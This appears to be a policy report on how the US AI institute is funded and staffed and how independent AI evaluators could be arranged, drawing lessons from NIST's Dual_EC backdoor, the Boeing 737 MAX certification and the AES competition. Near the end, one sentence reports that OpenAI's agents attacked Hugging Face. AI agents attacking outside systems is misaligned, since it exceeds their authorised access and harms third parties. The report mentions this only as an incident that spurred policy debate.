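A handful of private groups, mostly non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, already test models for developers. They bring specialist knowledge and can think of attacks that a company's own staff have missed. But their methods are still immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to get results that hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when researchers test groups of interacting agents rather than single models. An institute that buys these tests therefore has to check the methods carefully.

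In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

An evaluator inside the company could read internal test results, talk to engineers and raise concerns before release, and could learn much more than one who sees only the finished model. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that the pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. For now, the developer has a large say in which questions evaluators study, because it controls the access they need to answer them. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit outside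 evaluators' access or dispense with them altogether.

Evaluators will also learn less if a company's staff are afraid to speak to them. This concern arose at OpenAI, which dismissed three employees within weeks of Altman's endorsement for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

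Representative Jay Obernolte, who signed the 2023 letter to NIST, has drafted the Great American AI Act with Representative Lori Trahan. The draft would move the US institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The sponsors have not introduced the draft as a bill, and an unrelated dispute over state AI laws has nearly ended its chances in this Congress.

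Licensing could give the institute influence over what auditors test. The institute could require every auditor to test for help with biological weapons before it renews their licence. The developer couldn't then end auditing, but if it were free to choose its auditor, it could replace a strict one with a lenient one. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), records a similar worry that auditors can come to serve the companies that hire them. Anthropic, itself a developer, has called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

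In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a more direct solution to that problem, an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit and fund auditors and assign them to audits. A developer could no longer pick a friendly auditor, and an auditor wouldn't lose its next job for reporting bad news. But the clearinghouse would need a law or a binding contract to stop developers from refusing auditors access. Whoever runs it would also have to decide which risks every audit must cover, or developers and auditors would settle that between themselves.

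Others would still have developers pay, but would not tie the payment to any single audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund paid for by all the leading companies. One angry company could then do less damage to an evaluator's income, although several could still threaten to leave the fund together. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a developer-funded standards body that would test the models developers volunteer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this would let the institutions that need outside measurement measure themselves. Voluntary submission is probably the bigger weakness, because a developer could hold back the model that most needs testing.

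NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditors, but also wants the government to build its own capacity to evaluate models, as a backstop. For the US institute, that could mean repeating a sample of audits without telling the auditors in advance which ones. If private auditors did 30 audits a year, the institute might repeat three. Its staff would need the same access to the models as the auditors, and enough skill to tell whether a different result came from a careless auditor or from chance.

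## What happened when other agencies depended on partners for expertise?

Three older cases, two of them involving NIST itself, suggest that an agency can rely on partners who know more than it does if somebody can check their work and the agency acts on the findings. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator from the NSA that probably contained a backdoor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do part of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed. But NIST had earlier run a public competition in which outsiders designed and attacked new ciphers, and the winner is now used around the world.

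### The NSA's random number generator

Encryption depends on secret keys. Computers usually make those keys with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret starting value into a long run of digits that look random. An attacker who can predict the digits can work out the keys and read whatever they protect.

Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators in a guideline that NIST published in 2006. The NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had contributed it to X9, a private committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST staff also worked on that committee, and NIST adopted the generator in its own guideline.

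The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Adding s copies of P together gives a new point, written sP, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sP. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes sQ and outputs most of the resulting digits, then computes sP to get its next secret number.

Suppose the person who picked the constants secretly chose a number d and set P = dQ. The output almost reveals sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which yields the next secret number. Only this person can then predict everything the generator produces, because nobody knows how to find d from P and Q. Cryptographers call this kind of secret knowledge a trapdoor.

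NIST had plenty of warning. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes individual reports by seven experts who questioned the staff involved. One expert, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, reports that NIST staff asked in October 2004 where the constants had come from. The security company Cygnacom replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it. Members of X9, including NIST, knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible.

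In 2006 researchers found a second fault, a slight bias in the generator's output. Discarding more of the output would have removed the bias, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST accepted that. It would also have closed the trapdoor. In its smallest version the generator discards 16 of every 256 bits, so someone who knows d needs to try only 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Each further discarded bit doubles that number, and discarding 100 bits would make it more than a million trillion trillion.

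NIST let users generate their own constants, but a product had to include the NSA's to pass NIST's validation programme. By 2014, NIST knew of nobody who had asked it to validate different ones.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference in August 2007, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

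NIST changed its position on the Dual_EC generator six years later. In September 2013 the press published documents from Edward Snowden describing an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 removed it from the draft of a revised guideline. By then NIST had validated more than 50 encryption modules that included Dual_EC.

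The experts disagreed about how likely it was that the algorithm had a trapdoor. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it highly likely and Ron Rivest of MIT almost certain, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that anyone had deliberately weakened the algorithm. NIST's staff acknowledged to the experts that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one.

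### How far a lack of staff explains it

When NIST adopted Dual_EC, it had no expert on elliptic curves, and its staff divided their time among many projects. They concentrated on the generators they had contributed. Felten concluded that NIST had deferred to the NSA because the NSA had far more expertise.

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST employ more technical staff, and said NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Rivest thought NIST had "just a handful of cryptographers" and needed at least two for every standard, or about 40 to begin with. Lipner suggested bringing in visiting experts as well, but only to supplement a strong staff.

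More staff would probably have helped, but the shortage explains only part of the failure. Outsiders had already done the difficult mathematics and explained the result to NIST for free. NIST could also have fixed the generator easily by choosing new constants at random in public, as Felten pointed out. It kept the generator unchanged because the Department of Defense was already using it and a trapdoor seemed unlikely. An expert on elliptic curves might have argued harder against this decision, but it rested mainly on trust in the NSA.

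In its internal review, NIST also blamed poor record-keeping over a multiyear project and an insular group that discounted outside criticism. Preneel could not rule out that the NSA had pressured NIST's staff or managers, because the experts had not seen the original documents.

NIST's legal position may have made it harder to refuse the NSA. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, and a 1989 agreement let either agency take an unresolved dispute about a security technique to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought the NSA might have read this as a veto, which he considered improper. The clause was still in force when NIST approved Dual_EC, and the agencies didn't drop it until 2010.

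In its reply to the review, NIST (2015) reported that it had put another $6 million into cryptographic security work after Congress increased its funding. It planned to hire more cryptographers, without setting a target, and to revise its agreement with the NSA. It also said it would publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. The extra money equals about two-fifths of the US AI institute's present budget, and it arrived only after the damage was public.

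### Boeing employees working for the FAA

A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft in the United States until the FAA has certified it. The agency doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work, including to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA expanded this practice in 2005 with a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives then checked parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

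There is a good case for this arrangement. The people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that builds it, and a government that duplicated all their work would need a huge staff. But a representative who finds a problem has to report it even though that could delay their own employer's product.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

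After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that this had weakened the agency's oversight. In several cases, Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew something important about safety and did not tell the agency, because no rule required them to. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing instead.

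In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, 39% of representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

Even when the FAA reviewed Boeing's work, it could miss what Boeing had left out. Reviewers who start from a partner's document easily adopt its assumptions. In 2013, two batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had failed to notice.

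In other cases the FAA's technical experts did find a problem, and their managers overruled them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, and accuses the managers of supporting Boeing's business interests. Hiring more engineers wouldn't have prevented this unless someone had also protected their right to reject a design.

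The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and examined only Boeing's programme. The FAA had been delegating work for decades, and the report mentions significant advances in aviation safety over the 20 years before the crashes. So the evidence counts against how the FAA delegated to Boeing much more than against delegation in general.

Congress seems to have taken a similar view. In December 2020 it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each new representative instead of leaving the choice to the company, and companies may not interfere with the representatives' work. Before delegating checks on critical safety features, the agency must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Those assumptions mattered a great deal with MCAS, because Boeing had expected pilots to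 recognise the problem and respond quickly.

The embedded evaluators that AI developers promised in 2026 are in a similar position to a Boeing representative. An evaluator who works inside a company, and perhaps depends on it for income, will need a duty to report to someone outside it and protection when they do.

### A competition that let rivals do the checking

NIST's first encryption standard, from the 1970s, made many cryptographers suspicious. IBM designed the cipher, but the NSA advised on changes that nobody explained at the time. One change protected the cipher against an attack that outside researchers discovered only years later. Another weakened it by shortening the key. For years, outsiders couldn't tell which changes had strengthened the cipher and which had weakened it.

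NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), publicly. It asked for designs in September 1997 and accepted 15 the following year. It then asked cryptographers to help analyse them and chose five finalists after reviewing the results (NIST, 2001). A second round of public analysis ended in May 2000. On 2 October that year, NIST announced it had chosen Rijndael, a design by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it published the final standard in November 2001.

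NIST's staff tested the entries themselves instead of just counting votes. Route Fifty's *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (2000) reports that the tests covered speed and versatility on different kinds of computer. Slides from NIST describe how the staff compared the five finalists on one criterion after another before choosing. Nobody had found a successful attack on any finalist, so the decision depended largely on performance and flexibility. Picking the second-best finalist would therefore have been a fairly minor mistake, since it too was secure as far as anyone knew.

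The NSA took part in this competition too, but outsiders could see at least some of its contribution. It tested how the finalists would perform in hardware, and its report was public by May 2000, according to NIST. By contrast, some of the NSA's comments to NIST on Dual_EC never entered the public record.

Each team in the competition wanted its own cipher to win, so it had a reason to look for faults in the others. Other cryptographers could then repeat the published attacks, which is usually much easier than inventing them. NIST therefore needed staff who could understand the arguments and run careful comparisons, but it didn't need to employ the world's best codebreakers.

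The process took more than four years from the call for designs to the standard. NIST has since said it will use competitions where experts haven't agreed on the best approach, though it recognises that they are slow and expensive.

In 2016 NIST began using the same method to find encryption that could withstand future quantum computers, and it published the first three standards in August 2024. In July 2022 NIST kept a design called SIKE in the competition for further study. Later that month two researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST's staff had missed the weakness, as had other cryptographers for years, but the open process exposed it before anyone had to rely on the design.

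### What separated success from failure

NIST succeeded with AES and failed with Dual_EC a few years later, though its cryptography group was probably no smaller when it approved Dual_EC than when it chose AES. The number of experts on the payroll therefore can't be the main difference between success and failure. The effect of criticism had changed. An attack on an AES candidate could eliminate that candidate from the competition. NIST heard about the attack on Dual_EC several times, but it wanted evidence that someone was actually using the trapdoor, which only the NSA could have supplied. At Boeing, some of the people who saw problems had no duty to tell the FAA about them.

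An AI institute could easily repeat NIST's mistake. Say a developer reports that its model gives novices no useful help with a pathogen, and an outside biologist objects that the tasks were too hard. If the institute asks the biologist to prove that the model is dangerous, it will probably never get an answer, because only the developer has the records and the unrestricted model. It should instead ask the developer for enough material to repeat the test with easier tasks.

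An institute can make up for a small staff by opening its work to outsiders, but only when it can publish that work. For example, it could hold a public competition to design tests of coding ability or ways to detect cheating. For weapons-related tests and unreleased models, the institute, like the FAA, has few outsiders to correct a partner's mistakes, so it needs its own specialists and managers who will back them.

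### Where the comparison with AI testing is weak

The FAA and the cryptographers at NIST had a kind of influence that most AI institutes lack. Boeing could not sell the MAX without FAA certification, and US government agencies have to follow NIST's encryption standards, which companies elsewhere often adopt too. An AI institute's mistakes may do less direct harm, because a developer can usually release its model whatever the institute finds.

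The same lack of power makes good partners harder to attract. Cryptographers spent years on AES partly because the winner would protect information all over the world. Researchers have much less to gain from working on a test that no developer has to use. The FAA could withhold a certificate until Boeing answered its questions, but an AI institute that asks too many unwelcome questions may lose access to the next model.

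AI test results are also harder to interpret than attacks on ciphers. A successful attack shows that a cipher is weak, but a low score on a biology test may mean that the model is safe, the test is bad or the testers are inexperienced. Deciding between these explanations takes more expertise than following a published attack. Ciphers also stay the same while people study them, whereas a developer may replace an AI model several times in the four years that NIST spent on AES. Both differences suggest that an AI institute needs more of its own experts than the encryption cases alone would imply.

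Three well-known cases can't show how often partnerships fail, because investigators write long reports about crashes and scandals, but few people study partnerships that worked without incident.

NIST also has less authority this time. The law gave it the authority to set encryption standards for unclassified government systems, but it failed to use that authority with Dual_EC. The June 2026 executive order gives it only a consulting role. Better staff would improve its advice, but the NSA could still ignore it.

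## How has the US institute been funded?

Since 2024 Congress has let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the US institute. A $10 million loan from another government fund raised the total to about $15 million in both 2025 and 2026. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, but the institute began that year on stopgap funding, without the loan. The conditions on the money give NIST's managers, other agencies and congressional committees a say in what the institute studies.

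### The budget year by year

The US government's fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The institute began in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, without any money of its own, so NIST had to pay for the first work from its existing budget. The following January, a group of senators asked for $10 million, and Congress later allowed up to that amount.

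For 2025, the Biden administration asked for $47.7 million more for NIST's work on AI. Congress instead extended the previous year's budget for the full twelve months, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the institute got $10 million again.

The Trump administration wanted to cut NIST's 2026 budget by $325 million. MeriTalk reported that the administration justified the cut by saying NIST had funded school curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda", a reason unrelated to AI. Congress refused and raised NIST's total from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion.

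| Fiscal year | Request | What Congress provided | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million for the institute, from a group of senators | Up to $10 million | NIST's existing budget at the start |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | $10 million, under a full-year continuing resolution | About $5 million from the loan |
| 2026 | A cut of $325 million to NIST as a whole | Up to $10 million for the institute; at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | About $5 million from the loan |
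| 2027 | $27 million for the institute | A stopgap to 11 December 2026, mostly at 2026 levels | The loan period has ended |

NIST's large budget increase in 2026 did little for its own scientists. About $663 million of the $690 million increase went to earmarks, projects chosen by individual members of Congress, according to figures in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST had no earmarks in 2025. Excluding earmarks, its research account shrank from $857 million to $844 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee could fairly claim to have rejected a $150 million cut to research and standards, but NIST, the institute's parent agency, had no new research money to share with it.

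### Why the figures for 2026 differ

Sources that give the US institute's 2026 budget as $10 million count only what Congress provided. The Institute for Progress gives $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. The loan was spread over 2025 and 2026, so the same method gives a 2025 budget of about $15 million too. Both figures for 2026 are correct, but $15 million is the better guide to what the US institute could spend.

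In the statement that accompanied the 2026 law, lawmakers set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement across all of NIST, and allowed "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through the institute. Reports that the institute received $55 million are mistaken. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), addressed to the leading appropriators, also separates the two amounts.

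Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI in the bill, and gave the institute up to $10 million, with no minimum. Even ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), which supported the funding, blurred this distinction by writing that the bill gave NIST "up to" $55 million.

This difference gives NIST's managers a lot of control. If they had spent $49 million on other AI projects and only $6 million on the institute, they would have met the $55 million minimum and stayed under the $10 million maximum. The institute would have lost two-fifths of its expected appropriation without Congress cutting anything.

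### Who can move the money

NIST pays for most of its laboratory research from one large account. Congress usually sets the account's size by law and explains in a separate report how it wants NIST to divide the money. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), gives the account $1 billion, including about $275 million in earmarks. The bill's text on NIST doesn't mention the institute, whose share appears only in the committee's report.

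A committee report doesn't have the force of law, but an agency that ignores one has to ask the same committee for money the next year. Congress went further in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, by directing agencies to follow the accompanying statement and barring them from moving money away from a listed programme without the committees' approval. This may not protect the institute, because a manager who spends less than an "up to" amount can say nothing has been cut.

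The same flexibility could help the institute. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's research account is about $1.1 billion and that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it, or about $770 million. Doubling the safety institute's $10 million budget would take 1.3% of that discretionary money. But the money already funds work in NIST's six laboratories, so a director would have to take the increase from other scientists, and the next director could reverse the decision.

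H.R. 8845 makes the money available until NIST has spent it, so what is left on 30 September doesn't expire. This suits research well, because an institute that began a two-year study of safeguards could save part of this year's money for the second year. However, NIST's managers could still use the savings for something else.

The Technology Modernization Fund loan had a narrower purpose. The institute was to develop good practice in managing risk, assess whether models have capabilities with both civilian and military or harmful uses, and help federal agencies adopt AI securely. The Institute for Progress thinks this work overlaps enough with the institute's present duties for the loan to count as part of its ordinary budget. That seems right for testing whether models can help with pathogens, but the loan would be harder to justify for studying whether chatbots harm lonely teenagers. The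 institute presumably also has to repay at least part of the loan from later budgets, which leaves less money for future research questions.

The executive branch has other ways to find money without waiting for Congress:

- The Commerce Department has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for a secure computer cluster, but it suits one-off purchases better than permanent salaries.
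- Other agencies can buy evaluations from the institute under a law called the Economy Act. The buyer would then choose the question, so an institute that relied on these sales could end up as a testing contractor for the rest of the government.
- Agencies can lend the institute staff, as they do for the TRAINS Taskforce, though it could lose them at short notice.

The Institute for Progress regards sales to other agencies and borrowed staff as stopgaps that are too small to support even a limited version of the institute. It also favours a charitable NIST Foundation, which would need a new law.

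### What the 2027 proposals would pay for

The administration's 2027 request is the first to include a large increase for the institute. It would add $16.053 million, bring the total to $27 million and support 34 new posts for AI-related work. The $11 million "base" that the Institute for Progress gives is probably the existing $10 million plus $947,000 of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget, because those two amounts and the $16.053 million increase add up to exactly $27 million.

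The same request contains a second $11 million figure, which can be confused with the first. According to the House Science Committee, this $11 million is the larger part of the increase and would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million of the increase would go towards researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

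The first part leaves the institute plenty of room to choose its own questions. The second is more mixed, because money for publishing would help an institute that has had trouble releasing its assessments, but the reference to American values exposes it to political argument about what it should look for. If a minister decided that a model's opinions on immigration were the urgent question, the institute could hardly object that the money was meant for something else.

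The administration also wants to shrink NIST as a whole. Its total request of $853.9 million is 54% below the 2026 level. Much of the difference comes from dropping earmarks, but excluding earmarks, the research account would still fall by about $115 million, or 14%. Work on quantum technology would lose $28 million, and work on biotechnology and biomanufacturing would lose $19 million. The institute would have more AI testers but fewer NIST biologists to consult.

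In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the institute less, "up to $15,000,000". This would leave the institute with about the same amount as before, because the 50% increase on the $10 million that Congress provided in 2026 would only replace the expired loan.

The committee told NIST to use some of that money for a grant programme on hardware security for AI chips and on ways of verifying where the chips are. It did not say how large the programme should be. If the grants took $4 million, the institute would have $11 million for everything else, compared with roughly $15 million in 2026. Congress chose the subject, and the institute would have to do less of its own work to fund it. The subject may well deserve a grant programme, though, since governments that restrict exports of AI chips need to know where the chips end up.

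The committee also gave NIST several tasks with deadlines and no separate funding. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to produce a voluntary framework for keeping AI systems secure throughout their use, covering suppliers, data protection and continuous testing. By the same deadline, it would have to consult on the security of open-source models and publish guidance. NIST could give some of this work to other divisions, but the institute would still have to help, because the committee named it in connection with the framework and it knows the most about open models.

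The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills in November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the agency should support, but shows no separate amount for the institute. The House total for NIST is about $1.3 billion, including earmarks.

The final amounts could still change considerably. The House committee approved its bill by only 32 votes to 28, and Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) predicted that the two chambers would move closer together in negotiations, as they usually do. Congress ignored most of the cuts to science that the administration requested in 2026, so the institute's supporters have some reason to hope that Congress will keep the increase and reject the cuts.

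### What happens when the budget is late

Congress has often finished the budget months after the fiscal year began. Fiscal 2026 started with a 43-day government shutdown, followed by a continuing resolution that lasted until 30 January, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills for Federal Science Agencies* (2026). On 23 January, Trump signed the law that funds NIST (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026). Agencies then had 45 days to submit their spending plans, so NIST could have been more than five months into the fiscal year before Congress saw its plan.

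Congress was late again for fiscal year 2027, having passed none of the regular spending bills by 1 October, according to Congressional Research Service findings in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A continuing resolution signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December 2026, mostly at 2026 levels.

For the institute, "2026 levels" means the $10 million appropriation without the loan. The stopgap covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year, so the institute gets roughly $2 million. Unless it has saved some of its earlier money, it has to spend at two-thirds of last year's rate just as the White House is asking it to expand. It also can't safely offer permanent jobs to 34 people when it doesn't know whether Congress will fund them.

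A continuing resolution also affects which questions the institute studies. These laws normally stop agencies from starting activities that had no funding the year before, so the chip-security grants, for example, would have to wait. A new test of a familiar risk could probably go ahead as part of the institute's existing work, but a cautious manager would put off anything expensive. The safest course is to continue last year's projects, even if a model released over the summer has made a different question more urgent.

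Congress is likely to pass another stopgap resolution next. In mid-November the chair of the Senate committee, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The White House has since sent Congress a list of exemptions it wants in the next resolution, and the two parties still have to agree on overall spending. Exemptions let chosen programmes grow before a full budget passes, so one could give the institute its increase early. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* names only exemptions for munitions, a battleship and missile defence.

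If Congress extends the old budget for the whole year, as it did in 2025, the institute will probably stay at $10 million until October 2027. Neither the $27 million request nor the House's $15 million would then take effect.

### Bills that would set a budget in law

The institute has received appropriations without an authorization of its own. Several bills would give it one, but none would provide money directly.

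The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, has gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, in a package of ten AI bills that its chairman welcomed in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The act would write the institute into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the current appropriation but $7 million less than the administration has requested. If appropriators treated $20 million as a cap, the bill could limit the institute's growth in the year the White House wanted it to expand.

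Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to "undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work on the number before the full House voted. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million.

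The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the institute may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that cap as well. An institute with $100 million and a tight cap on experts might have to spend much of the money on outside contractors.

A version of the bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study to recommend how much funding the institute should have, what further authority it needs, and whether it should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The secretary of commerce would decide whether to carry out the study. An independent review might be more useful, since a secretary who wanted a small institute could choose not to order the study.

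The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan's draft on licensed auditors, also has a section on the institute. The draft would limit state AI laws too, so the institute's funding would depend on a bargain over subjects largely unrelated to its budget.

The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (Young, Cantwell and colleagues, 2026, *S. 3952*), which would establish AI standards, measurements and evaluation tools, and support research. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Like Obernolte's bill, it could better protect the institute from a hostile secretary of commerce, but the institute would still depend on appropriators for money each year.

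### The case for more money and the case for restraint

A larger budget has unusually broad support. In 2025 ARI organised a letter asking for more money for NIST, and two dozen advocacy groups, academic institutions and AI companies signed it. The April 2026 letter to House appropriators asked for full funding of NIST's AI work on the grounds that the work helps the United States keep its lead in AI. Some of the companies that signed the 2025 letter may have wanted a more capable federal tester partly because the alternative could be stricter state rules. That possible motive doesn't make the request wrong, but it is a reason not to treat their support as independent evidence of what the institute needs.

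The administration agrees in principle that more funding would help. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). He added that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. At the same hearing, Obernolte said the true cost would be closer to $100 million a year, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of $84 million.

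Obernolte spoke a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said the incident showed how urgent the institute's work was. The incident shows why governments need people who understand such systems, but a bigger budget would not have given the institute control over what OpenAI did internally.

The Institute for Progress has a better argument about timing. The administration prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, so the figure doesn't reflect the jump in cyber capabilities that alarmed the government in April. The think tank's comparison with Britain is much weaker. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. But a test of whether a model can write an attack on a power grid costs about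 the same in either country, so the larger government doesn't need a proportionally larger institute.

Advocates of restraint have mostly argued about federal spending in general. The House Republicans' summary of their 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, says approvingly that the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and returns them to their core missions. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that the committee's chairman, Tom Cole, had presented the 2026 package as part of an effort "to rein in runaway spending". The House Appropriations Committee Democrats called the 2027 bill an attack on American science. Neither argument helps much in deciding how to fund the institute, which would cost about 0.03% of the bill's $77 billion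 even at the requested $27 million.

Two more specific arguments for restraint deserve more weight. First, NIST's research account is likely to shrink, so a larger institute could mean fewer people working on encryption, biology and other subjects that AI testers also depend on. Second, nobody has shown that the institute could make good use of ten times its present appropriation within a year or two. Obernolte made a similar point when he withdrew his amendment.

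Both are good reasons to increase the budget in steps and to add new money to NIST's account instead of moving it from other laboratories, but neither justifies making the existing money so uncertain. If Congress changed "up to $15,000,000" to "no less than $15,000,000" and paid for the chip grants separately, the institute could hire people and plan studies with much more confidence, and the only extra cost would be the grants.

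## Can the US institute hire and keep the people it needs, and what would a full staff cost?

The US institute can recruit some very good people but would struggle to recruit many quickly, and federal rules make new staff easy to lose. It probably employs between 30 and 45 people. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped institute would cost $84 million a year, which works out at about 184 people. The estimate seems roughly right for the tasks the government has already assigned, although some of its assumptions are weak.

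### How many people work there

NIST budgets for its AI work as a single programme, which includes the institute and teams in other divisions. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the programme used 67 full-time equivalents in 2025 and has a budget for 82 in 2026. It would have 111 in 2027 if Congress agreed to the White House's request. These are estimates, because NIST charges many salaries to a shared account and divides the cost among its projects afterwards.

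The institute gets less than a fifth of the programme's appropriation, so its own staff must be well below 82. Dividing its budget by the cost per employee gives a rough figure. The Institute for Progress allows about $456,000 a person, including contracts and computing, and at that rate $15 million pays for 33 people. CBO (2024), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the average NIST employee at $270,000 in 2025. With the same allowance for contracts and computing added, $15 million pays for 43. Now that the loan from the Technology Modernization Fund has ended, the remaining $10 million would support only 22 to 29 people, unless the US institute has savings.

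More is known about the senior staff. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported in April 2024 that the institute had a leadership team of seven. One of the new members was Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Others came from Stanford, the University of Southern California and elsewhere in government. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, when Transformer wrote that the institute was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. So a government salary doesn't rule out hiring first-rate people, at least in small numbers.

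### The cuts of 2025 and the departures since

In February 2025 the new administration prepared to dismiss NIST's probationary employees, who are early in a federal job and have little protection against dismissal. Fortune (2025) cited reports that as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff would lose their jobs, and Lawfare gave the number as 497. Axios wrote that the cuts left the institute "gutted".

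The actual cuts were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one in seven of those at risk, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that subsidise American chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act, so at most 31 could have worked at the institute. None of the 73 were technical staff, so the cuts seem to have spared the institute's engineers and scientists.

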